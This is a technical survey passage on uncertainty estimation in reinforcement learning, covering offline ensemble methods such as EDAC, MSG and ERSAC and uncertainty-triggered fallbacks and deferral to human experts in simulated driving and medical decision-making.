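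EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) trains its critics to have different gradients with respect to the action. It adds the average similarity between these gradients at recorded actions to the training loss, with a weight η. If the gradients in a two-dimensional action space have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, the standard deviation of the critics' values at distance *k* from a recorded action is 0.71*k* in every direction.

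EDAC needed 50 critics for Hopper and 10 for the other two robots. With 50 critics, raising η from 0 to 1 increased the score on Hopper's medium data from 7.3 to 101.6 but lowered it on random data from 25.3 to 6.7, so η needs tuning too. Rewarding disagreement directly worked badly on Walker2d's expert data, because the critics then disagreed about recorded actions as well. Diversifying the slopes does not change the estimates at recorded actions.

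Training time is moderate because the critics can run in parallel. On Hopper, a thousand training steps took 31 seconds with EDAC, 44 with 500 critics, 38 with CQL and 21 with ordinary SAC.

### One target or many

SAC-N and EDAC give all their critics the same target, which earlier sections suggested was a mistake. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a shared pessimistic target can make an estimate optimistic.

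An agent can compute a lower bound on a value in two ways. The bound is the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next step's value, and the agent computes the bound only after training. With shared targets, the agent computes the bound at every training step and trains all the critics towards it.

The analysis uses infinitely wide networks, as for RND and UVU. Let *d* be the one-step disagreement at the next states and actions, meaning the part of each random starting function that the data have not corrected. Let the matrix *C* describe how much raising the target of each recorded step raises the estimates at those next inputs. Repeated TD updates carry an effect backwards through the sum

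$$B=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$$

After many updates, both methods have the same estimate before the penalty. The penalties are

$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\,d)^2\big]}\qquad\qquad\text{shared: }B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]}$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The independent penalty is the standard deviation of something, so it cannot be negative. The shared penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations, and the weights in *B* can be negative.

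A small linear model shows how this happens. The value of an input is a weighted sum of four features, and each critic starts with random weights that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dataset has two transitions, both with a reward of zero, and γ is 0.9:

| Transition | Features now | Features at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.8, 0.3, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

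No recorded input uses the third or fourth feature, so training never changes *w*₃ or *w*₄, and these weights continue to differ between critics. The value of transition B's next step is *w*₄, so transition B trains *w*₂ towards 0.9*w*₄.

With independent targets, each critic learns *w*₂ = 0.9*w*₄. Its value for the next step of transition A is then −0.72*w*₄ + 0.3*w*₃, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The lower bound is −0.78.

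With shared targets, the lower bound on *w*₄ is −1, so every critic learns *w*₂ = −0.9. The next step of A has a feature of −0.8, which turns this low weight into a high value of 0.72 + 0.3*w*₃. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the "lower bound" is 0.42, which is above zero even though the agent has no evidence of any reward. Lowering one target has raised an estimate elsewhere, and because every critic has the same *w*₂, the spread between critics does not reflect the uncertainty about it.

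Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems with linear models and found at least one such optimistic estimate in 221 of them.

Under the same formula, the shared penalty can also be far too large. This can happen when all the weights in *B* are positive, because the penalty then adds up standard deviations along a path, as novelty bonuses do. The two penalties are equal when only one quantity is unknown, as in the three-state chain.

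In another test, the policy moved steadily right along a line, with no data for a stretch in the middle. Independent targets gave high uncertainty to the left of this gap, where the policy still had to cross it, and low uncertainty to the right. Shared targets also gave reasonable lower bounds here. However, the disagreement became very small as networks set up to match the infinite-width theory grew wider, while it kept the desired pattern in wide networks set up to keep learning features. Ordinary ensembles may therefore work partly for reasons outside this theory, which UVU's theorem also relies on.

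### MSG and the ant in the maze

Ghasemipour and colleagues built independent targets into an algorithm called Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG):

1. Train *N* separate critics, each towards its own TD target.
2. Adjust the policy to maximise the mean of the critics' estimates minus 4 or 8 times their standard deviation.
3. If needed, add a CQL-style term to each critic's loss, with weight α, that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones.

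Step 2 separates the strength of the penalty from the number of critics. SAC-N strengthens its penalty by adding critics, and by An and colleagues' approximation it would need about 19,000 of them to subtract four standard deviations from the mean estimate.

The hardest test was AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze from one corner to the opposite corner. The runs in the dataset follow arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join pieces of different runs. It gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. The table compares MSG with published scores for CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the best earlier method. "Play" and "diverse" refer to two ways of collecting the data.

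| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |
| Average | 50.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 83.6 |

More critics helped most in the large mazes. When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched MSG to shared targets, a two-line code change, it failed completely in the medium and large mazes with both 4 and 64 critics. This is the strongest evidence for independent targets, but the failure need not come from hidden optimism. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), who use ensembles in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, blame excessive pessimism. Rewards in AntMaze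 are many steps away, so a penalty that adds up standard deviations could easily outweigh them. Neither group's evidence settles whether optimism or pessimism caused the failure.

On the simpler robot tasks, the choice mattered less. A shared minimum did as well as MSG with four critics, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's scores did not change. SAC-N did well on Hopper with hundreds of critics, which shows that a large shared ensemble can still work when researchers choose its size for the task.

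Independent critics are expensive. MSG with 64 critics trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper substitutes from image recognition and similar fields:

| Substitute for 64 networks | How it saves computation | Speed relative to one critic |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | One network with a separate output for each member | 88% |
| Multi-input multi-output | One network that processes all the members' inputs together | 61% |
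| Batch ensemble | Shared weights, which each member rescales slightly | 29% |

All three were competitive on the simple robot tasks but failed in AntMaze with most settings. UVU might have the same problem, because its heads also share their lower layers.

### Staying close to the data

Many offline methods avoid the problem without asking how uncertain a value is. CQL adds a term to the usual loss:

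$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here μ is a policy that favours actions with high estimates, and *D* is the dataset. Training lowers the value of any action with a high estimate, unless the action appears in the data often enough for the second part to raise its value again. IQL never evaluates the critic on unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions in each state and imitates those actions. TD3+BC keeps an ordinary actor and critic but also rewards the policy for staying near the recorded action.

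All of these methods discourage actions that are missing from the dataset, even when the critic can predict their values well. An and colleagues found that their policies chose a wider range of actions than CQL's, which is consistent with their higher scores on mediocre data. On expert data, departing from the recorded actions gains little, and all the methods score well.

Ensembles also have trouble when data are narrow. Critics trained only on good actions have no data from which to infer the value of bad ones, and all 64 can make the same wrong estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG needed the CQL-style term on expert-only data, and also on Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can make the robot fall. CQL was less sensitive to its settings than MSG on those two robots. Even in AntMaze, the best setting for MSG with 64 critics included the term in five of the six tasks,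 so MSG's success there is partly due to CQL's idea.

Simpler methods can also do better on small datasets. On 5,000 steps of people manipulating a pen with a robotic hand, SAC-N scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for plain imitation. EDAC scored 52.1, close to CQL's published 55.8, but An and colleagues got only 35.2 when they ran CQL themselves.

Discrepancies like this make small differences between published scores hard to interpret. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's AntMaze scores either, so they used the published ones. They also chose the best of eight settings for each maze by running the resulting policies in it, which an agent with only a dataset cannot do. An and colleagues likewise tuned their ensembles for each task. Tuning matters enough that later versions of TD3+BC came close to the ensembles' scores on D4RL without estimating any uncertainty.

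One-step novelty can also be enough. SAC-RND subtracts RND's prediction error for the policy's action from the estimated value, and it scored comparably to ensembles on D4RL. It also includes the penalty for the policy's next action in the TD target, so the penalty spreads back to earlier states, as happened with Zanger and colleagues' intrinsic reward prior. This may explain why RND worked here even though it did worse than chance in the task-rejection test.

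An offline agent's uncertainty estimate also doesn't need to be as accurate as a Thompson sampling agent's. It mainly has to give a penalty that is large for unsupported actions and small for supported ones, since researchers usually tune the penalty's coefficient.

### Sets of plausible values

SAC-N uses the lowest critic estimate for each action, so it can assign a policy a lower value than any single critic does. Suppose one critic estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. The minimum is 0 for both actions, so a policy that picks between them with equal probability also gets a value of 0, even though each critic alone would give it 5.

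Chenreddy and Delage (2026) address this in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, ERSAC, describes the value of all the actions in a state as a list of numbers, with one number per action. It collects the plausible lists into a set and scores the policy by the worst list in that set. They compare three shapes:

- A **box** allows every action to have its lowest value at once, which makes ERSAC identical to SAC-N.
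- A **convex hull** allows only the critics' own lists and weighted averages of them. In the example, it values the random policy at 5.
- An **ellipsoid** summarises the lists by their mean μ and covariance Σ.

For the ellipsoid, the worst-case value of a policy with action probabilities π is

$$\pi^{\top}\mu-\rho\,\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\Sigma\,\pi}$$

where ρ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is again a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation, but for the policy as a whole instead of each action separately. In the example, the errors for the two actions cancel and the penalty on the random policy is zero. Policies trained with the box were consistently less random than the others, as the example would suggest.

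Chenreddy and Delage collected data with cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies, because a policy's attitude to risk determines which actions it leaves out. A random policy scores 0 and a reference policy, which was optimal in RiverSwim, scores 100. The ellipsoid in this table covers 90% of the critics' lists.

| Task | Data | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Policy that collected the data |
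|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 10 steps per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| RiverSwim | 1,000 steps per state | 99 | 99 | 100 | 5 |
| CartPole | 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 | 89 |

The shape of the set matters most when data are scarce. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, 1,000 steps were too few for any of the methods to match the policy that collected the data. Another version of ERSAC replaces the ensemble with an epistemic neural network, which supplies μ and Σ directly. It scored about as well as the ensemble with much less computation, and it ranked among the top three methods on all five Atari games tested.

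Ghasemipour and colleagues' objection to shared targets still applies to ERSAC, because all its critics learn from the same target. Chenreddy and Delage note that, without regularisation, training could collapse the whole set to a single point, much as fitting an independent random target removes uncertainty in TD learning. The experiments cover only tasks with few possible actions. It is unclear whether a better-shaped set would help in AntMaze, where sharing targets was the main problem.

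### From fixed data to live learning

An agent can train on recorded data first and then continue learning in the real environment. Its pessimism may then hinder learning, because it avoids uncertain actions that it could now test. New experience also differs from the recorded data, and performance often drops at first.

Wen and colleagues keep the same ensemble and pessimistic rule throughout. They also train the critics and the policy so that their outputs change little when the state changes slightly, which makes nearby unfamiliar states cause fewer problems. In an initial test, they trained agents on expert HalfCheetah data and then added data from a mediocre policy to imitate the change. All the agents got worse at first. CQL and IQL did not recover, while Wen and colleagues' agent declined less and then improved.

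*Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUAL, which uses uncertainty to explore instead. DUAL starts from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences of states and actions. During offline training, it compresses this model into a policy that produces an action in a single step. It then approximates the posterior over the policy's last-layer weights with a Gaussian whose width comes from the curvature of the policy's training loss.

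To act, the agent samples several policies from this Gaussian and averages their actions. It adds more noise when these policies disagree and when the environment has just deviated from the model's prediction.

After a million live steps, DUAL averaged 81.9 on six AntMaze tasks, compared with 71.7 for the best other diffusion-based agent and 66.6 for IQL. Its lead over the best other agent was narrower on nine robot datasets, at 89.9 to 89.0. Removing the sampled policies lowered DUAL's score from 88.2 to 83.4 on Hopper's medium data, and from 48.0 to 30.8 on a version of Hopper with changed friction. Variation from a different random source did not help on a slippery grid, which suggests that the gain comes from more than extra noise.

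However, DUAL measures uncertainty about which action to take, not about how much reward will follow. The sampled policies may choose different actions when two are equally good, even if the agent knows both values exactly, and they may all choose the same action even if its value is unknown. The width of the Gaussian also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the training loss multiplies each action's log-probability by its estimated value. Making all the rewards ten times larger would shrink the standard deviation of the weights to about a third of its original size without any new evidence.

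## A driving agent that falls back when its values are uncertain

A trained agent can also use its uncertainty to decide when not to act on its estimates. In the GoToDoor experiment, the agent could reject a task before starting it. A vehicle already on the road cannot do that, so it needs a fallback, such as a cautious manoeuvre or a person who takes over. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) built an agent with such a fallback for a simulated truck.

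### Ten value estimates and a limit

The truck drives on a one-way highway with three lanes and 25 cars, whose preferred speeds range from 15 to 35 metres per second. Once a second, the agent decides whether to change lanes and whether to speed up, slow down or brake hard. It earns more reward for driving faster and loses 10 points if it collides, drives too close to another vehicle or forces one to brake hard.

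The agent uses Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions and ten separate networks. After training it takes the action with the highest average value, but considers only actions whose coefficient of variation is below a limit:

$$c_v(s,a)=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the ten values}}{\text{mean of the ten values}}<0.02$$

If no action meets this condition, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

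Hoel and colleagues chose the limit by observing the agent in familiar traffic. After about four million training steps, the coefficient for the chosen actions settled at around 0.01 with little spread, so they set the limit at twice that. Even with the limit switched off, the agent completed its test episodes in familiar traffic without collisions. An ordinary DQN agent also learned to avoid collisions in these episodes but had occasional ones later in training.

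The trained agents then faced situations that were missing from training. In one, a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The truck was travelling at 25 m/s and could see 200 metres. It needed 312 metres to stop with gentle braking at 1 m/s², but only 78 with hard braking. The DQN agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's average values also favoured keeping the same speed, but the coefficient exceeded the limit as soon as the stopped vehicle came into view, and the truck braked hard in time.

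In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The DQN agent pulled out in front of it and caused a collision. For the ensemble agent, the coefficient for changing lanes was above 0.025, over the limit of 0.02, while the coefficient for staying in the lane and braking gently was about 0.015. The agent waited until the car had passed before changing lanes. With oncoming vehicles, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2. These demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

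Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured collision rates at intersections with up to four other cars. The coefficient averaged 0.04 in familiar traffic, and 99% of its values were below 0.15, so they set the limit at 0.2. The fallback was to give way, braking harder than usual. The limit eliminated the occasional collisions that remained in the 100 familiar test episodes. This worked because some situations are rare even in the training data, so the networks have had little chance to learn to cancel their different priors there. When the other cars drove at up to 20 m/s, compared with at most 12 m/s in training, the limit prevented most collisions, and the agent used the fallback more often as the speed rose.

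Dividing by the mean makes the limit independent of reward scale, but the ratio becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. If the mean is negative, the ratio is also negative and stays below any positive limit, however much the networks disagree. This matters more at the intersection, where a collision gives a reward of −1, than on the highway, where most rewards are positive.

### Hidden cars and unfamiliar speeds

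A truck approaching a blind intersection faces a risk that no amount of training can remove, because a car may or may not be hidden behind the building on the corner. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, separate this risk from the agent's ignorance. Each network *k* predicts the whole distribution of returns as a set of quantiles Z_{k,τ}. The agent trusts its decision only if both of these conditions hold:

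$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k Z_{k,\tau}\big]<\sigma_a^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau Z_{k,\tau}\big]<\sigma_e^2$$

The aleatoric condition averages the networks and measures the spread of the returns. The epistemic condition averages each network's returns and measures the spread between networks. Suppose crossing safely is worth 10 and a collision −10. If every network predicts a 10% chance of a collision, the aleatoric standard deviation is 6 and the epistemic one is 0. If half the networks predict a certain success and half a certain collision, the aleatoric standard deviation is 0 and the epistemic one is 10.

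The table shows results from 1,000 test episodes in dense but familiar traffic, averaged over five training runs. The other cars ignored the truck, which made collisions more common than they would be in reality.

| Agent | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0 | 31.7 |
| Value ensemble with priors, no limit | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Quantile ensemble, no limit | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| Quantile ensemble, σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
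| Quantile ensemble, σ_a = 1.0 | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| Quantile ensemble, σ_a = 1.5 and σ_e = 1.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

With an aleatoric limit of 1.5, the agent still had a few collisions. Tightening that limit to 1.0 avoided them but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Adding an epistemic limit instead also avoided them, and added less than two seconds. The last few collisions therefore seem to have come mainly from situations the agent had rarely encountered.

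Hoel and colleagues tested the agent in unfamiliar situations by raising the top speed of the other cars from 15 to 25 m/s and removing the blind corners. Collisions rose significantly when there was no limit on epistemic uncertainty. A strict limit on the value ensemble's uncertainty reduced them almost to zero, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting after 100 seconds.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. At a blind corner, the truck can slow down until it sees more. In sparse traffic, an agent trained to give more weight to bad outcomes slowed down in this way. Its collision rate was 0.1%, compared with 10.8% for a risk-neutral agent, but its average crossing took 24 seconds instead of 16. When the agent doesn't know how to handle fast cars, it should use the fallback, and its developers can add such cars to its training.

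Clinicians also distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed them about how an AI that prescribes medicines should hand over difficult cases. When the uncertainty was aleatoric, 71.0% preferred a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. When it was epistemic, 36.9% preferred the summary and 46.9% wanted the system to abstain.

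### Uncertainty about crashing

Other researchers measure uncertainty about collisions instead of values. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained networks to predict from a camera image whether a planned movement would end in a crash. Each network produces a score *f*, which the function L(*y*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*y*)) turns into a probability. The robot uses a cautious version:

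$$\tilde P=L\big(\text{mean of } f+\lambda\times\text{standard deviation of } f\big)$$

If the scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, the mean alone gives a 5% chance of a crash, but with λ = 2 the cautious probability is 73%. The robot multiplies this probability by the square of its speed to get the penalty for a crash, so it slows down where it is unsure and needs no separate fallback.

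A small drone using this method crashed less often during training, especially at high speed, but took longer to reach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s. In simulation, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant to check whether general caution would work as well. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one improved it only by greatly slowing the drone. The uncertainty estimate therefore contained some information about where the drone should be careful.

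Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, used the variance of predicted collision probabilities to steer a simulated vehicle around a moving obstacle representing a pedestrian. They rejected value uncertainty because it would mix uncertainty about collisions with uncertainty about the vehicle's other objectives. When they added sensor noise or hid the obstacle's position or speed, their agent had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. Collision uncertainty is easier to interpret than value uncertainty, but it covers only one kind of harm, usually only a few seconds ahead.

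### When a clinician would do better

High uncertainty alone does not justify handing over control, because the person taking over may do worse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Piatrashyn et al., 2026) describes a standard rule in which the system defers if its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, extend this idea to treatments that last many steps. Their method starts with a fixed treatment policy and records of what clinicians did. It draws several models of how patients respond, all consistent with the records, and works backwards from the last step. In each model, it compares the long-term value of using the policy now with the value of deferring now. It defers if

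$$P\big(V_{\text{policy now}}<V_{\text{clinician now}}-c\big)>\tau$$

where *c* is the cost of a clinician's time and τ is the accepted probability of a worse outcome. Suppose eight of ten models value the policy at 80 and two value it at 20, while all ten value the clinician's choice at 70. With *c* = 5, the policy looks better on average, at 68 against 65. But deferring is better in two of the ten models, so the system defers if τ is 0.1.

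Both values account for later deferrals, which matters because a mistake now is less serious if a clinician will probably step in at the next visit, and more serious if it causes irreversible harm. The driving agent's networks instead estimate the value of a policy that never uses the fallback. Joshi and colleagues report a better balance between long-term outcomes and the number of deferrals on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data in which patients' responses changed over time.

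*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. Common treatments have consistently poor outcomes in these patients, while rare ones can have high value estimates based on little data.

### Agents that ask for help

Several experiments from 2026 let an agent ask for advice when its uncertainty was high. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car could ask a rule-based driver for help during training but not afterwards. It asked when either kind of uncertainty was high compared with recent levels. It then followed the advice for five steps and could not ask again for the next five.

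With advice available for half of training, the car later crossed 74% of intersections successfully in fairly dense traffic, compared with 67% without advice. In the densest traffic, it crossed 61% with advice and 55% without. When advice was available for three-quarters of training, success fell to 64% in fairly dense traffic and 47% in the densest, which suggests that the agent had relied on it too much. Advice that lasted only one step did not help either. Abouelazm and colleagues also made the trained car stop when its aleatoric uncertainty was unusually high. This raised success from 74% to 76%, a small gain compared with the variation between runs.

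In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) let an agent in a small grid world consult a language model when the agent's uncertainty passed a limit. Consulting the model did not help in familiar settings, but the agent earned a reward of 0.95 in altered ones.

The quality of the existing controller also matters. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared methods that consult such a controller, using 50 or 100 runs per method and task. They made the controller worse by tuning it badly, biasing its actions or adding noise to its observations. No method was best in every case, and the performance of some collapsed when the controller was less well tuned at deployment.

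### A pessimist with a mentor

In all these systems, an alarm depends on the agent's models or networks noticing that something is wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an ideal agent that treats anything unprecedented as a possible disaster. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
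2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

If an event *E* has never happened, the agent's experience can't distinguish the real world, μ, from an imaginary world, μ_E, that is identical until *E* happens and gives zero reward from then on. The evidence therefore can't make μ_E less likely relative to μ. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers. An action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another action or defer.

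The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the initial probability the agent gives to the real world, and *c_E* is the initial probability of μ_E divided by that of μ. If both numbers are 1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.9999%. Starting with a period in which the mentor makes every decision can help, because the agent then learns more about the real world before it acts.

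The main advantage is that designers don't have to describe the disaster in advance. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also falls towards zero, and its policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's.

The proof requires the agent's initial beliefs to include the real world, the mentor's actual policy and the imaginary world μ_E. The event must therefore be simple enough for the agent's models to recognise. Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The guarantee covers only what the agent does, so the mentor must be someone who would not cause the disaster. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. An agent this cautious would also avoid unprecedented good events as well as bad ones.

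This proof works because the pessimistic agent always considers a world in which the new event is disastrous. It does not apply to a value ensemble, because ten trained networks may all predict that the event will be fine.

### Errors that all the networks share

Suppose that each network's estimate is

$$Q_k=Q+b+e_k$$

where *Q* is the true value, *b* is an error common to all the networks and *e_k* is an error specific to network *k*. The spread between networks depends only on the individual errors. Adding networks measures that spread more precisely, but never reveals *b*.

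Lütjens and colleagues found a possible case of this. They trained an agent around simulated pedestrians that moved aside for it. When they tested it around others that did not, its uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the new pedestrians may have looked familiar, because cooperative ones also walk in a straight line when they are far away. Dropout, which they used alongside the ensemble, may also be a cause because it tends to underestimate uncertainty.

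Networks can also all learn the same wrong goal. A delivery robot might train only in buildings where parcels go to a desk beside the lift. The reward is for reaching the desk, but every network could learn to value reaching the lift, because the two were always together. In a building with the desk at the other end of the corridor, all ten networks might then agree on sending the robot to the lift. Prior functions would not necessarily help, because both the lift and the desk are familiar. An ensemble also does not test whether the reward itself is correct. If the designers forgot to penalise blocking a fire exit, the networks can agree on the value of a route that blocks one.

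### Choosing a limit and a fallback

A stricter limit catches more dangers but causes more false alarms. At the intersection, the agent made four decisions a second for up to 20 seconds. If its uncertainty exceeded the limit in 1% of decisions in familiar traffic, and these false alarms were independent, 55% of crossings lasting the full 20 seconds would include at least one. In practice, false alarms would tend to occur together, so the figure would be lower. Choosing the limit using familiar traffic controls the rate of false alarms but doesn't show how many dangers the agent would miss. Hoel and colleagues left a more systematic way of choosing the limit to future work.

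The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where the agent uses it. Hard braking avoided the stopped vehicle, but it could cause a collision if another vehicle were following closely. In the 2021 experiments, the truck stopped only if it could do so before the intersection, because stopping inside would have caused more collisions. At 15 m/s, with a maximum braking rate of 3 m/s², it needs about 38 metres to stop. When it was too late to stop before the intersection, the agent took the action it already preferred, despite its uncertainty. Detecting high uncertainty is therefore useful only if it happens early enough for the truck to stop. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would still need a separate safety system underneath the learned agent.

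### Evidence that the alarm works

Good driving in familiar traffic is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimate works. In the 2021 experiments, the number of networks and the scale of the priors had little effect on performance in familiar traffic. But with too few networks or too small a prior, the agent failed to recognise danger when the other cars drove faster. Developers therefore have to test the fallback in situations they did not use to train the agent or to choose the uncertainty limit that triggers it.

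The most direct test would be to run the agent in simulation without its fallback, record collisions and other serious failures, and count how many the alarm flagged in time. The developers would then repeat the runs with the fallback on to see whether it prevents those failures or causes new ones. The tests should include cases in which the networks are likely to make the same error, such as pedestrians who look familiar but behave differently, or a goal that has moved away from its usual landmark.

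If the limit is meant to represent a particular size of error, the developers must also check the standard deviations against actual value errors, separately for familiar and unfamiliar situations, and repeat the check whenever they change the rewards.

The number of tests matters too. If an agent has no collisions in 100 independent trials, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a collision, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%, or one collision in 330 trials. These limits apply only to traffic like that in the test.
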